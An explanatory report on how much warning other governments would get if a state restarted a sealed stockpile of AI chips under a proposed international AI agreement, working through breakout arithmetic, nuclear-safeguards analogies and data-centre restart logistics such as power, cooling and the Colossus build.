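# Warning time before a sealed stockpile of AI chips runs again

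## What a sealed chip stockpile is and why warning matters

A sealed stockpile of AI chips is a store of processors that stay switched off behind tamper-evident seals, while inspectors check that none have been moved or started up. Nobody has built one. The idea appears in proposals for international agreements that would limit how far states may develop AI. Such an agreement could leave a country owning more chips than it may lawfully run, so its drafters would have to decide what to do with the rest. Seals would not prevent a state that changed its mind from restarting the chips, so the arrangement's value to everyone else depends on how much warning they would get.

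### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. A model is a collection of hundreds of billions of numbers, or in some cases trillions, called parameters. Training means passing data through the model and adjusting the parameters repeatedly until the outputs improve. Researchers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). After training, the parameters stay fixed and the model can be used to answer questions, a stage called inference.

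AI chips are usually measured against Nvidia's H100, which performs about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision common in AI work. One H100-equivalent is that much computing capacity from any chip, which is tiny compared with what a modern training run uses. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculated that sixteen H100s at realistic efficiency would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP) and two years to reach 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴. By that year some thirty models had passed 10²⁵, according to a *Summary* of the same proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the California research nonprofit where Scher and his co-authors work.

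The table extends the same calculation to larger clusters. The figures are illustrative and assume that each chip works equally fast regardless of cluster size, which is not quite true of real clusters.

| H100-equivalents working together | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours |

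Developers use thousands of chips both to save time and because large models don't fit in one chip's memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so just storing a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would fill 25 of them. Developers therefore spread both the model and the data over many chips, which have to exchange partial results continually so that they all keep adjusting the same model. Scher and colleagues note that, with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much more bandwidth between chips than inference does, so a thousand chips in crates would still need high-bandwidth connections before they could work as a training cluster.

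Inspectors could make large training runs harder by limiting the speed of links between chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The outside links are fast enough to send out the words of an answer but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. They also caution against relying too heavily on this limit, because methods for training across distant sites are improving, and several data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a run that once needed a single large hall.

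### Where a surplus would come from, and what could be done with it

An agreement that caps training removes one of the main reasons for owning large clusters of AI chips. The MIRI draft caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model and 10²³ for further training of an existing one, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve any run above 10²². Owners could use idle training clusters for inference, which the draft permits, but nobody can say in advance how many of the chips that would occupy. Other chips would go unused because inspectors could not establish what they were doing. Factories would keep making new chips unless the governments in charge used their power under the draft to limit production.

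Each batch of surplus chips can be run by its owner on permitted work under monitoring, sealed in storage, or destroyed.

An owner would like monitored use best, because the chips keep earning money. It is also the hardest option for the other side to check, because the monitoring body (the inspectors who verify that states keep the agreement) must tell permitted from prohibited computation inside a machine that does both. Inspectors could measure power and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. But rerunning needs a computing facility that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart say would be very hard to achieve, and most of the methods they survey need years of research before anyone could use them.

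Storage simplifies the inspectors' job to checking that all the chips are present and switched off. The owner also keeps the chips, which are expensive. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would cost about $3 billion at the same price. Storage also makes sense if better monitoring is on the way. Security features on the chip itself might eventually let inspectors check its use remotely. Scher and colleagues adopt an earlier estimate that good ones would take two to five years to develop, and add that engineers might then retrofit existing chips in one to two years. A government could plausibly accept sealing its chips for that long even if it would never agree to destroy them.

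Reversibility also makes a stockpile dangerous, and the danger can grow while the chips sit unused. Historically, better algorithms have cut the computation needed to train a model of given ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, 10,000 chips sealed for two years could then do the work that would have taken 90,000 when they were sealed. The MIRI draft bans much of the relevant research partly for this reason, though nobody knows how well such a ban would hold. The draft would also prohibit the design of more powerful AI chips. As a side effect, this would protect stored chips from obsolescence, which in an ordinary market would take away much of their value within a few years.

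Destroying the chips permanently removes the danger they pose, but it also destroys the owner's asset. A state that wanted to cheat would then have to make or smuggle replacements. Scher and colleagues considered requiring destruction but decided against it. They grant that it would lengthen breakout time, and suggest it could do so to a decade or more if the chip industry were eliminated too. But they doubt that the extra time is clearly worth losing every useful thing the chips could do.

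The United States and China would each own a sealed stockpile and monitor the other's. Each would presumably prefer to store its own surplus chips and have its rival's destroyed. Since neither will get that, storage for both is a natural compromise. That compromise is only as good as each side's confidence that it would find out in time if the other began to take its chips out.

### The MIRI draft

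MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft in November 2025. It is the most useful worked example here because it has treaty text with numbers for all three uses of a surplus chip. Its purpose is to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, until researchers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council, and would at first be its only members. A technical body under the Council would serve as the monitoring body.

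Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity would have to go to a site that its government has declared to the monitoring body, if the chips sit together or have fast links between them. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would qualify. The drafters chose this threshold because, based on the two-year calculation above, someone who stayed under it could not reach the prohibited scale in any practical time, and because very few private people own that much hardware. Governments would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find and consolidate these clusters, and they would have to keep a register of them and give notice of transfers.

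At declared sites, chips could keep running as long as inspectors could verify what they were used for. If the monitoring body judged that its methods could not give enough assurance of this, the operator would have to switch the hardware off, and inspectors or some other approved means would have to confirm continually that it stayed off. Seals like those used on nuclear material would be an obvious candidate for part of this monitoring. Owners could destroy chips only under supervision and by approved methods. A broken or surplus chip would count as a working one until the monitoring body had certified its destruction, so owners could not write chips off on paper and keep them.

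Under these rules, large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, and the clause on switching off does not require anyone to remove the chips from the building. A "stockpile" might therefore be a warehouse full of crates or a complete data centre with the power off and its cooling and cabling still in place. The difference matters a great deal for warning because restarting one would be very different from restarting the other.

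This is one group's proposal, and no government has adopted it. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not exist and that many of its numbers are best guesses. The proposal assumes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe, a view many AI researchers do not share. Aaron Scher is also an author of the 2024 study of verification methods, so that study is not an independent check on it.

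No publicly known agreement in force puts AI chips under seal, and diplomacy is still far from producing one. The US and China are to share methods for testing models and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents as part of a dialogue on AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of their content or timing. In early December the two leaders were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

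### Open and secret breakout

Breakout, a term from nuclear arms control, here means using chips for prohibited computation before others can stop it. A state could do this openly or secretly.

In an open breakout, the government expels the inspectors or cuts the seals while they watch. The MIRI draft lets a state withdraw lawfully with twelve months' notice, during which the coalition may act to make sure that the departing state does not keep the means to build superintelligence. A state that breaks out openly skips that year. Everyone knows within hours, so the outcome depends on whether foreign governments decide on a response and act before the engineers get the chips running. Inspection cannot settle this, and Scher and colleagues say that methods for catching secret violations do not prevent open ones. For open violations they rely on enforcement, starting with diplomatic pressure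 and sanctions and, as a last resort, using cyber or military action against the facilities.

In a secret breakout, the state tries to keep the seals looking intact. It might swap the real chips for dummies and move the real ones elsewhere, or run them in place while a doctored camera feed shows a dark hall. The outcome depends on how long the deception lasts, and a state that moves the chips still has to run them somewhere. Scher and colleagues think that data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites as small as 10,000. They consider it unclear whether a site of 1,000 could be found, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. A site of 1,000 chips might therefore escape notice, and by the table's figures it could pass the draft's limit on training in 12 days.

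A careful government would probably mix the two. It could prepare quietly through legal, ordinary-looking steps, such as building a hall, ordering cooling equipment and hiring technicians, and cut the seals openly only when everything else was ready. The open phase would then be short, so the other governments' warning would come largely from the preparations. They would have to interpret these correctly while there was still an innocent explanation.

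For any sealed stockpile, it matters whether other governments would learn of a restart early enough to act. Under the MIRI draft, a state has five days to answer a formal inquiry about a suspected violation. The Executive Council decides by consensus, so on a literal reading the United States or China could block any finding against itself. Its rival would then have to decide alone whether to impose sanctions or go further. How much computation a state would need for something truly dangerous is unknown, and it may be far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. But 10,000 chips already running when the inquiry arrived could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the answer was due.

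## How warning time is calculated

A government watching a rival's sealed stockpile needs to estimate how many days would remain, once it was sure that a breakout was under way, before the breakout succeeded. The calculation fits on one line:

warning time = preparation time + breakout time − day of the alarm

Day 0 is the day the state begins preparing, such as by converting a building. Preparation time runs from day 0 until the first prohibited act, which for a sealed stockpile is usually breaking the seals. Breakout time runs from that act until the state has completed a stated amount of prohibited computation. The sum of the two gives the day the state finishes. The alarm comes when the other side is confident enough to act, and warning time is the time from the alarm until the state finishes.

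An alarm during the preparations gives more warning than the breakout time, because the state must still finish preparing before it can break out. If the only evidence is a broken seal, the warning time is the breakout time minus the detection delay, which is the time between the breaking of the seal and the monitoring side learning of it. Warning is therefore normally shorter than the breakout time. If the delay is longer than the breakout, the warning time is negative, meaning the state finished before anyone raised the alarm.

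Preparation time is the length of the whole preparation phase, which can be shorter than the sum of its tasks because some overlap. If a state orders cooling equipment while electricians are still laying cable, adding the time for each task would overstate the warning time. Outsiders may notice a building site without knowing whether work began last week or three months ago, so they cannot tell how far into the phase the alarm came. In practice they would estimate how much preparation remained and add the breakout time. This is equivalent to subtracting the time before the alarm from the total preparation time, then adding the breakout time. A ten-day error in the estimate of remaining preparation produces a ten-day error in the warning time.

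Warning is useful only if it is longer than the response time, which is the time needed to confirm the alarm, decide what to do and do it. Forty days of warning would not be enough for a government that needed sixty days to respond. The last day on which an alarm would still help is therefore the finishing day minus the response time.

### What counts as finishing

The finishing day depends on how much computation the state is trying to complete. One possible target is the MIRI draft's legal limit for a new model, 10²⁴ FLOP. Another is the size of the largest training runs companies have carried out, which is hundreds of times greater.

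To turn either figure into days, one needs the speed of the cluster. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI hardware and training, defines one H100-equivalent as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. That is twice the 989 trillion operations a second usually quoted for the H100, because Epoch counts arithmetic on shorter, 8-bit numbers, which it believes most of the largest training runs now use. Chips in a real cluster fall well short of their peak speed, partly because they spend time waiting for data from one another. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation in their own cost estimates. With the same assumption, 100,000 H100-equivalents would deliver:

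100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

A stockpile of that size is plausible. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre in the world, Colossus 1 in Memphis, held about 100,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch's count, and the record has since doubled roughly every seven months.

At this speed the cluster would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2.8 hours. It would need about 58 days to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. In September 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Grok 4's predecessor, Grok 3, used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure Epoch rates as more precise than most. Larger runs may well have taken place, since developers often don't publish these figures. In *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative invited forecasts on whether anyone would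 reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. A run of that size would take the same 100,000 chips about 117 days.

The main reason to count to 10²⁴ operations is caution. The dangerous scale is unknown and a limit set too high could do enormous harm, so Scher and colleagues set theirs low. The limit is not absurdly low, since DeepSeek-V3 took only about three times as much computation. The 100,000-chip cluster could match DeepSeek-V3's total in under nine hours.

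On the other hand, a state would risk a lot for little benefit if it broke a treaty to train a model weaker than those already widely used. To gain an advantage, it would have to train a much stronger one, which with 2025 methods probably means a training run on the scale of Grok 4's. The larger figure therefore better describes what a state would want today.

A warning-time estimate would get less accurate the longer the chips stayed in storage. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, work that takes 58 days now would take under three weeks after one year and about a week after two. Treaty drafters would do better to base inspections on the low estimate and treat the high one as the warning they might get if things go well.

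### A worked example

Suppose a state has 100,000 H100-equivalents in a sealed store and nowhere to run them. On day 0 it starts converting an industrial building, which takes 103 days. On day 103 it breaks the seals, moves the chips and spends 19 days installing them. Computation starts on day 122. These inputs are illustrative, though the 103 and 19 days are based on the unusually fast construction of Colossus 1.

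For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the breakout time is 77 days, with 19 days of installation and 58 days of computation. The state breaks the seals on day 103, so it finishes on day 180. If the other side raises the alarm on day 60, when the building is a little over half converted, it has 120 days of warning. If it notices nothing until day 104, it has 76 days of warning.

If the target is only 10²⁴ FLOP, the run finishes within hours of starting, so the state is done on day 122. The alarm on day 60 then gives 62 days of warning, and the alarm on day 104 gives 18. The table adds two intermediate or larger targets, using Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

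| Completion point | Length of run | Finishing day | Warning if alarm is on day 60 | Warning if alarm is on day 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI draft limit) | 2.8 hours | 122 | 62 days | 18 days |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4) | 2.5 days | 124 | 64 days | 20 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 58 days | 180 | 120 days | 76 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 117 days | 239 | 179 days | 135 days |

Training with as much compute as GPT-4 used, 21 times the draft limit, adds only two days to the breakout time. Up to that scale, nearly all the breakout time is spent installing the chips, so the exact threshold hardly matters. At larger scales, the training run takes up most of the time.

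If the other side needs 30 days to respond (a placeholder figure chosen only for the arithmetic), it could raise the alarm as late as day 150, four weeks into the computation, and still stop a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To stop the state from passing 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to raise the alarm by day 92, eleven days before anyone touches a seal. Even a seal that reported the instant it broke would therefore be too late to protect the draft's own limit, so the alarm would have to come from detecting the building work.

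Secrecy shortens the warning further. If the state hid the broken seals for 30 days, for example by leaving dummy chips in the racks, the alarm would come on day 133. That would be 47 days before the larger run finished, but 11 days after the state had passed 10²⁴ FLOP.

Some of the example's simplifications make the warning look shorter than it would be. The 58-day run assumes 50% utilisation, but Epoch AI's study of Grok 4's training resources suggests that a real run can be slower. Epoch estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, or 102 days on 100,000 H100s, which would imply that the chips averaged a little under 30% of their peak speed. With a 102-day run, the two alarms would give 164 and 120 days of warning instead of 120 and 76. The comparison is rough because Epoch based both the FLOP and the chip-hour estimates largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as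 often vague. A government deciding how early it must act would be wise to plan on the shorter run.

The example also assumes that no chip starts work until the last one is in place, which may overstate the warning time. If engineers installed chips at a steady rate over the 19 days and each began computing at once, about 11,000 chips would be running a little over two days after the seals broke, and together they would already have performed 10²⁴ FLOP. The alarm on day 104 would then leave about one day instead of 18. This is the state's best case, since engineers have to test a growing cluster as they go and can't easily add chips to a run that has already begun. For the larger target, starting early would save at most nine or ten days.

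The size of the stockpile matters much more for the larger target than for the smaller one. Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 19 months with 10,000 chips and a little over eight days with 700,000, which is about the number Epoch attributes to the largest data centre it knows of. Installing seven times as many chips would presumably take longer than 19 days, but a state with a big enough workforce could do much of the work in parallel. An agreement that measured warning by the length of a large training run would therefore need to cap the number of chips in each store, or at least the number that one state could bring together.

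### The nuclear method

This way of reasoning comes from the control of nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that states do not divert material into weapons, and it plans these inspections around "conversion time". The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as the time required to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb. The relevant amount of material is a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For chips, breakout time corresponds to conversion time, and the completion point corresponds to a significant quantity.

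The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary also sets timeliness goals, which are target times for detecting a diversion. These goals determine how often inspectors visit.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds and mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
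| The same materials in irradiated reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA bases its conversion times on pessimistic assumptions. It supposes that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested its processes with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb, so it doesn't count preparation time as warning. A monitoring body that took the same view of chips would assume that a hall with power and cooling was ready and that trained staff were available. In the worked example, it could then expect at most the breakout time as warning, which is 77 days for the larger run and 19 for the smaller.

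The 2001 glossary says that detection time should roughly match conversion time, but the goals are looser. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish its components in 7 to 10 days, while inspectors might not find out for a month. By the warning formula, that is about three weeks too late. The real gap would be somewhat smaller, because conversion time leaves out transporting the material and assembling the bomb. The goals also describe the longest acceptable delay, and a state can't be sure of going undetected for that long. Even so, when conversion takes ten days or less, inspections that may take a month to detect a diversion are better suited to deterring it than to interrupting it.

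An agreement on chips could set its inspection interval directly from the formula. If inspectors visit at regular intervals and the state acts just after a visit, the detection delay is as long as the interval, so the interval can't be longer than the breakout time minus the response time. With the placeholder response time of 30 days, inspectors would have to visit at least every 47 days to guard against a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the breakout time is 19 days, which is shorter than the response time, so no schedule of visits would be frequent enough.

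The American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter made the underlying argument in *Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules* (1976). He pointed out that a country could legally accumulate separated plutonium for its civilian reactors and come within hours of a bomb without plainly violating any agreement. Inspectors who looked only for diversion would have nothing to report until it was too late. He wrote that safeguards had to detect a government's approach to a bomb "in time for other governments to do something about it". In his view, material that was weeks, days or hours away from use in a weapon could not be effectively safeguarded.

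Wohlstetter argued that under the export rules of 1976, a country without nuclear weapons could get closer to a usable bomb, while keeping its promises, than the United States was in 1947. American bombs that year were stored in crates as parts, and a skilled team would have needed several days to assemble one. The United States had no such team at the time.

Crated chips beside a finished, empty hall would likewise violate nothing until the seals were broken. Wohlstetter proposed banning activities that could not give adequate warning. For chips, this might mean banning spare powered halls within a certain distance of a store, or in a country with a large sealed stockpile. Building the hall would then be the first violation. The total would still be 180 days, but 103 of them would count as breakout time instead of preparation time. The alarm would come earlier, because governments can act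 on a violation much sooner than on a suspicious but lawful building site.

Wohlstetter also gave an example of how an estimate of warning time can go wrong. In 1946, American planners hoped to "denature" plutonium, making it unsuitable for weapons by leaving it in reactors for longer. They expected this, together with strict international control, to guarantee two to three years of warning. Scientists from the wartime bomb project said almost immediately that denatured plutonium might still explode, though much less effectively, and by 1976 it was clear that even they had understated the danger. Officials and companies in several countries were still citing denaturing as a reassurance thirty years after the 1946 plan. Estimates for stored chips could go wrong in the same way, because they depend on today's algorithms and construction speeds, both of which could easily change while a treaty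 is in force.

### Where chips differ from nuclear material

After a state diverts nuclear material, inspectors can still search for it, and a government under pressure can hand it back. South Africa secretly built a handful of bombs, but later dismantled them and opened its material to inspection. A training run, by contrast, produces a file of parameters, which a state could copy as many times as it liked. For a model with a trillion parameters, the file would be about two terabytes, small enough to fit on a portable drive. If other governments bombed the data centre the day after the run, copies stored elsewhere would survive, and no inspector could certify that the last one was gone.

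A late response is therefore worth less for chips than for plutonium. The problem begins before the run finishes, because developers save usable copies of the model's parameters at intervals, partly to protect against hardware failures. If other governments stopped the run in the worked example halfway, on day 151, the state would keep a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about twelve times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. That model might be noticeably weaker than the finished one, or only slightly weaker. A government relying on the full 120 or 76 days of warning would be assuming that an almost finished model was worth nothing to its rival.

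The other difference is that chips can be reused after a training run, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium. A state that wants a second bomb needs another 8 kilograms or so, and inspectors have another chance to catch it taking them. A state that completed its first training run on day 180 could start another the same day and finish on day 238, without breaking any more seals. It could also use the chips to run many copies of the model it had just trained. Disabling the chips after day 180 would therefore still have some value, because it would prevent the second run and limit how widely the state could use the results of the first.

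## What stored chips need before they can run, and how long it takes

Chips taken out of storage need electricity, cooling, fast links to other chips and people who know how to run them. Moving the chips takes less time than arranging these, so the restart time, from breaking the seals to the start of useful computation, depends mostly on how many of them a state already has.

### The restart steps

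The table lists the steps roughly in order. The last column shows which steps need the chips and which a state could finish while the seals were intact.

| Step | What must be in place | Does it have to wait for the chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Release and transport | Lorries, loading equipment, a route to the hall | Yes |
| Building | Floor space, and a floor strong enough for heavy racks | No |
| Power | A grid connection or generators, with transformers and switchgear | No |
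| Cooling | Pumps, pipes, and plant outside to get rid of the heat | No |
| Racks | Cabinets, servers and power supplies | No, though the store may hold chips already mounted in racks |
| Network links | Switches, fibre and optical transceivers | No, apart from the final connections |
| Installation and testing | Technicians and a working hall | Yes |
| Staff and software | Engineers, training code and data | No |

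Only transport and installation have to wait until the stockpile is unsealed. A patient state could do the rest beforehand, and much of it at the same time, so the slowest job determines how long preparation takes. For a large cluster, that job is usually securing power, because transformers and switchgear (the cabinets of breakers and switches that route power and isolate faults) take a long time to arrive.

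Transport would probably take days. Each rack at Colossus 1, the Memphis cluster that xAI built in 2024, held 64 chips, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*. At that density, a stockpile of 100,000 chips would fill about 1,560 racks, or about 80 lorry loads if each lorry carried an assumed 20 racks. Storing bare chips would slow the state down more, because someone would have to build 12,500 eight-chip servers before installing anything. xAI did not have to build its own servers, because Supermicro and Dell each supplied about half of its racks, according to Glenn K. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist.

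Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip comes out as heat, and an ordinary building cannot remove it fast enough. Most of the servers at Colossus are liquid-cooled. Each rack has a pumping unit at its base and a heat exchanger in its rear door, and its servers draw about 80 kilowatts. An older data centre may have enough total power but still be unable to cool racks like these. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A state could spread the servers over more racks to make them easier to cool, but it would need more floor space and longer cables.

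Building the network is a large job in itself. Lockwood describes three layers of switches at Colossus, with a separate connection of 400 gigabits per second for every chip. If each layer could carry the full traffic, and the links between switches ran at 800 gigabits per second, 100,000 chips would need about 200,000 links. The longer links run over fibre, with an optical transceiver at each end to turn electrical signals into light. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the Colossus network, reported that it sustained 95% data throughput, against 60% for standard Ethernet, though NVIDIA was describing its own product. Even if the comparison is fair, a state using standard Ethernet would still have a working cluster, but a slower one.

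Testing comes last. Thousands of chips work on one calculation during training, so a single bad cable can hold up many of them, and engineers have to find such faults before a long run is worth starting. Testing the racks in batches as they arrive can save time. Colossus had almost 200 groups of 512 chips, which suits this approach. Nobody knows how many chips would fail after years in storage, and a high failure rate would lengthen testing.

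Preparing staff and software need not add any time. Under the MIRI draft, a state could keep running monitored clusters for permitted work, including training runs below the limit. Its engineers could practice on those clusters, with the same code they would run on the stored chips, until the seals were broken.

### Power for 100,000 chips

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment itself draws. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it equals the number of chips times the server power per chip, times 1.14 to cover switches and other equipment outside the servers. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 per chip, so for 100,000 H100s:

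100,000 × 1.275 kW × 1.14 ≈ 145 MW

Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add to this, so Epoch multiplies by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most other operators. The whole site would then need between about 175 and 205 MW at peak, about four times the 50 MW that Epoch estimates is enough for a small city like Albany, New York.

Another method gives a similar answer. Epoch AI also estimates, from the specifications of a newer Nvidia system, that a whole site draws 2.44 times as much power as its chips alone. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them would draw up to 171 MW.

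Newer chips would need less power for the same computing capacity. Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, had grown to about 1.48 million H100-equivalents by November 2026, with 1,246 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI. That is 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.45 in the calculation for actual H100s. A stockpile of 100,000 H100-equivalents of recent chips might therefore need only 100 to 120 MW for the whole site. An agreement that relied on power as a bottleneck would have to base its estimate on the chips actually stored, because H100 figures would overstate the power newer chips need.

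### The fast case: Colossus in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, leased a disused Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis and filled it with 100,000 H100s. Musk announced on 2 September 2024 that the cluster had come online over the weekend and had taken 122 days "from start to finish", as Fortune (2024) reported. NVIDIA gave the same figure in October for the building and the computer together, and added that 19 days passed between the first rack rolling onto the floor and the start of training. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company had been told to expect 24 months. All of these numbers come from companies with a reason to advertise their speed.

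The 19 days from the first rack's arrival to the start of training leave out the time spent on the building, cooling and power supply, since xAI must have had enough of each to start a run by then. They probably also leave out the time spent installing most of the chips. *Elon’s ‘Colossus’ Supercomputer Built With 100K H100 NVIDIA GPUs Goes Online*, a report from the hardware news site Wccftech, says that training began in July but the full cluster came online only at the end of August. If that is right, the first rack arrived between 12 June and 12 July, and all 100,000 chips were online 50 to 80 days later. Data Center Frontier reported Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that the entire system was set up in 19 days, against a normal four years, but Nvidia's press release claims only that training had begun.

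Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* reports that power held xAI's project back more than chips, cooling or networking did. The site had 8 MW in July 2024, according to Lockwood's notes, and its substation could deliver at most 50 MW. If the whole site uses about two kilowatts per chip, 8 MW would run about 4,000 H100s and 50 MW about 25,000. xAI made up the shortfall with portable gas generators. The local utility and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power producer, approved 150 MW of grid power and delivered it in stages, partly through a new substation.

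Even 150 MW is less than the 175 to 205 MW the cluster would need at full load. It may have been enough most of the time, because Epoch finds that data centres typically draw 60 to 80% of their capacity on average. The IEA reports that training can also make the load swing repeatedly by more than half of a data centre's rated server capacity within a second, and xAI installed large batteries to smooth these swings.

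Building and installation seem to have overlapped at Colossus, whereas the worked example treated them as separate phases of 103 and 19 days. Counting from the start of May, the first racks arrived somewhere between day 42 and day 72, and training started between day 61 and day 91, while other parts of the cluster were still unfinished. A state that overlapped the phases in this way would break the seals and start computing earlier. Even with only enough power for 4,000 chips at first, it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. An alarm on day 60 would give between four days and five weeks of warning for that target, compared with 62 days in the worked example.

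For a run the size of Grok 4's, the overlap matters much less, because the state needs most of its chips for most of the run. The overlap would matter more if the chips could not all work together. Lockwood mentions rumours that the four halls at Colossus, with 25,000 chips each, were not designed to run as a single system, although xAI describes the site as one interconnected cluster. A hall of that size would take about 234 days to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times as long as the whole cluster.

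xAI says it then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days. Its own timeline is harder to square with this, since it counts 276 days from groundbreaking in May 2024 to the full 200,000 in February 2025, and 122 plus 92 makes only 214. The sums work if the 92 days began around the start of November. But NVIDIA said on 28 October that the doubling was already under way. Depending on where one starts counting, the second 100,000 chips took three months or five.

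The three-month build, if one accepts that figure, is the best candidate for one faster than the original 122 days, but it had an existing site and an experienced workforce. Later projects have not clearly beaten it. Mississippi officials announced an xAI site in Southaven in January 2026 and expected it to open in February, but work may have started long before the announcement. As at Memphis, xAI was converting an existing building.

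Prefabrication might shorten setup further. *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor newsletter from Ambition Capital, describes container-sized one-megawatt modules, made by the data-centre company Crusoe, that arrive with cooling and racks installed and can be deployed in as little as three months. This would be no faster than xAI's best work, and 100,000 H100s would need around 150 modules. They would be more useful to a state that wanted to run a few thousand chips.

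### Ordinary building times and waiting lists

Most builders take much longer than xAI did. According to Epoch AI data reported by GlobeSt, the largest American sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI measures from the first visible land clearing or construction until the site reaches a gigawatt, about five times the power that 100,000 H100s need. A smaller site should be somewhat quicker, though it could still wait a year for one transformer.

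For a partly finished site, Epoch by default allows 150 days between the completion of the roof and first operation. This covers fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. Epoch pushes the date back if the cooling or power equipment is not in place by then. The entire first Colossus build took less than 150 days. For chips, Epoch assumes about three months between sale and deployment. Both figures are rules of thumb for commercial projects, and a government in a hurry could probably move faster.

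The longest waits are for electrical equipment. Transformers reduce the grid's voltage to a level the site can use, and too few factories make the large ones. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026), McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* and The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* give recent figures. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* gives a baseline from 2025.

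| Equipment | Delivery time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Power transformers, most sizes | More than 12 months | Rystad Energy, May 2026 |
| Power transformers, largest sizes | More than 24 months | Rystad Energy, May 2026 |
| Power transformers, largest sizes | 3 to 5 years | The Next Web, 2026 |
| Transformers, North America | Up to 50 weeks | McKinsey |
| Medium-voltage switchgear, North America | Up to 80 weeks | McKinsey |
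| Switchgear, average | 44 weeks | Wood Mackenzie, second quarter of 2025 |
| Gas turbines | Booked years ahead | The Next Web, 2026 |

The sources do not fully agree, partly because they cover different transformer sizes and markets. Some of the numbers may also be out of date. The Next Web's 2026 article gives an average American wait of 128 weeks for large power transformers, the same as Wood Mackenzie's average for the second quarter of 2025, so it may be repeating the older figure.

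Delivery times for chillers and optical transceivers are less well documented. McKinsey lists cooling systems among the possible roadblocks, along with the skilled workers who install and test equipment. A monitoring body would probably have to ask manufacturers for quotes to include chillers or transceivers in its estimates.

A state could avoid the grid by generating power on site. The IEA calculates that reliable gas power for a data centre takes 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the load, or roughly 230 to 350 MW of generators for 100,000 H100s. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is clearly faster at scale, because turbines are scarce too. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, had a backlog of 100 gigawatts in early 2026. But the extra capacity is for reliability, and a state training one model could tolerate some outages, because it can resume from the last saved copy of the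 parameters.

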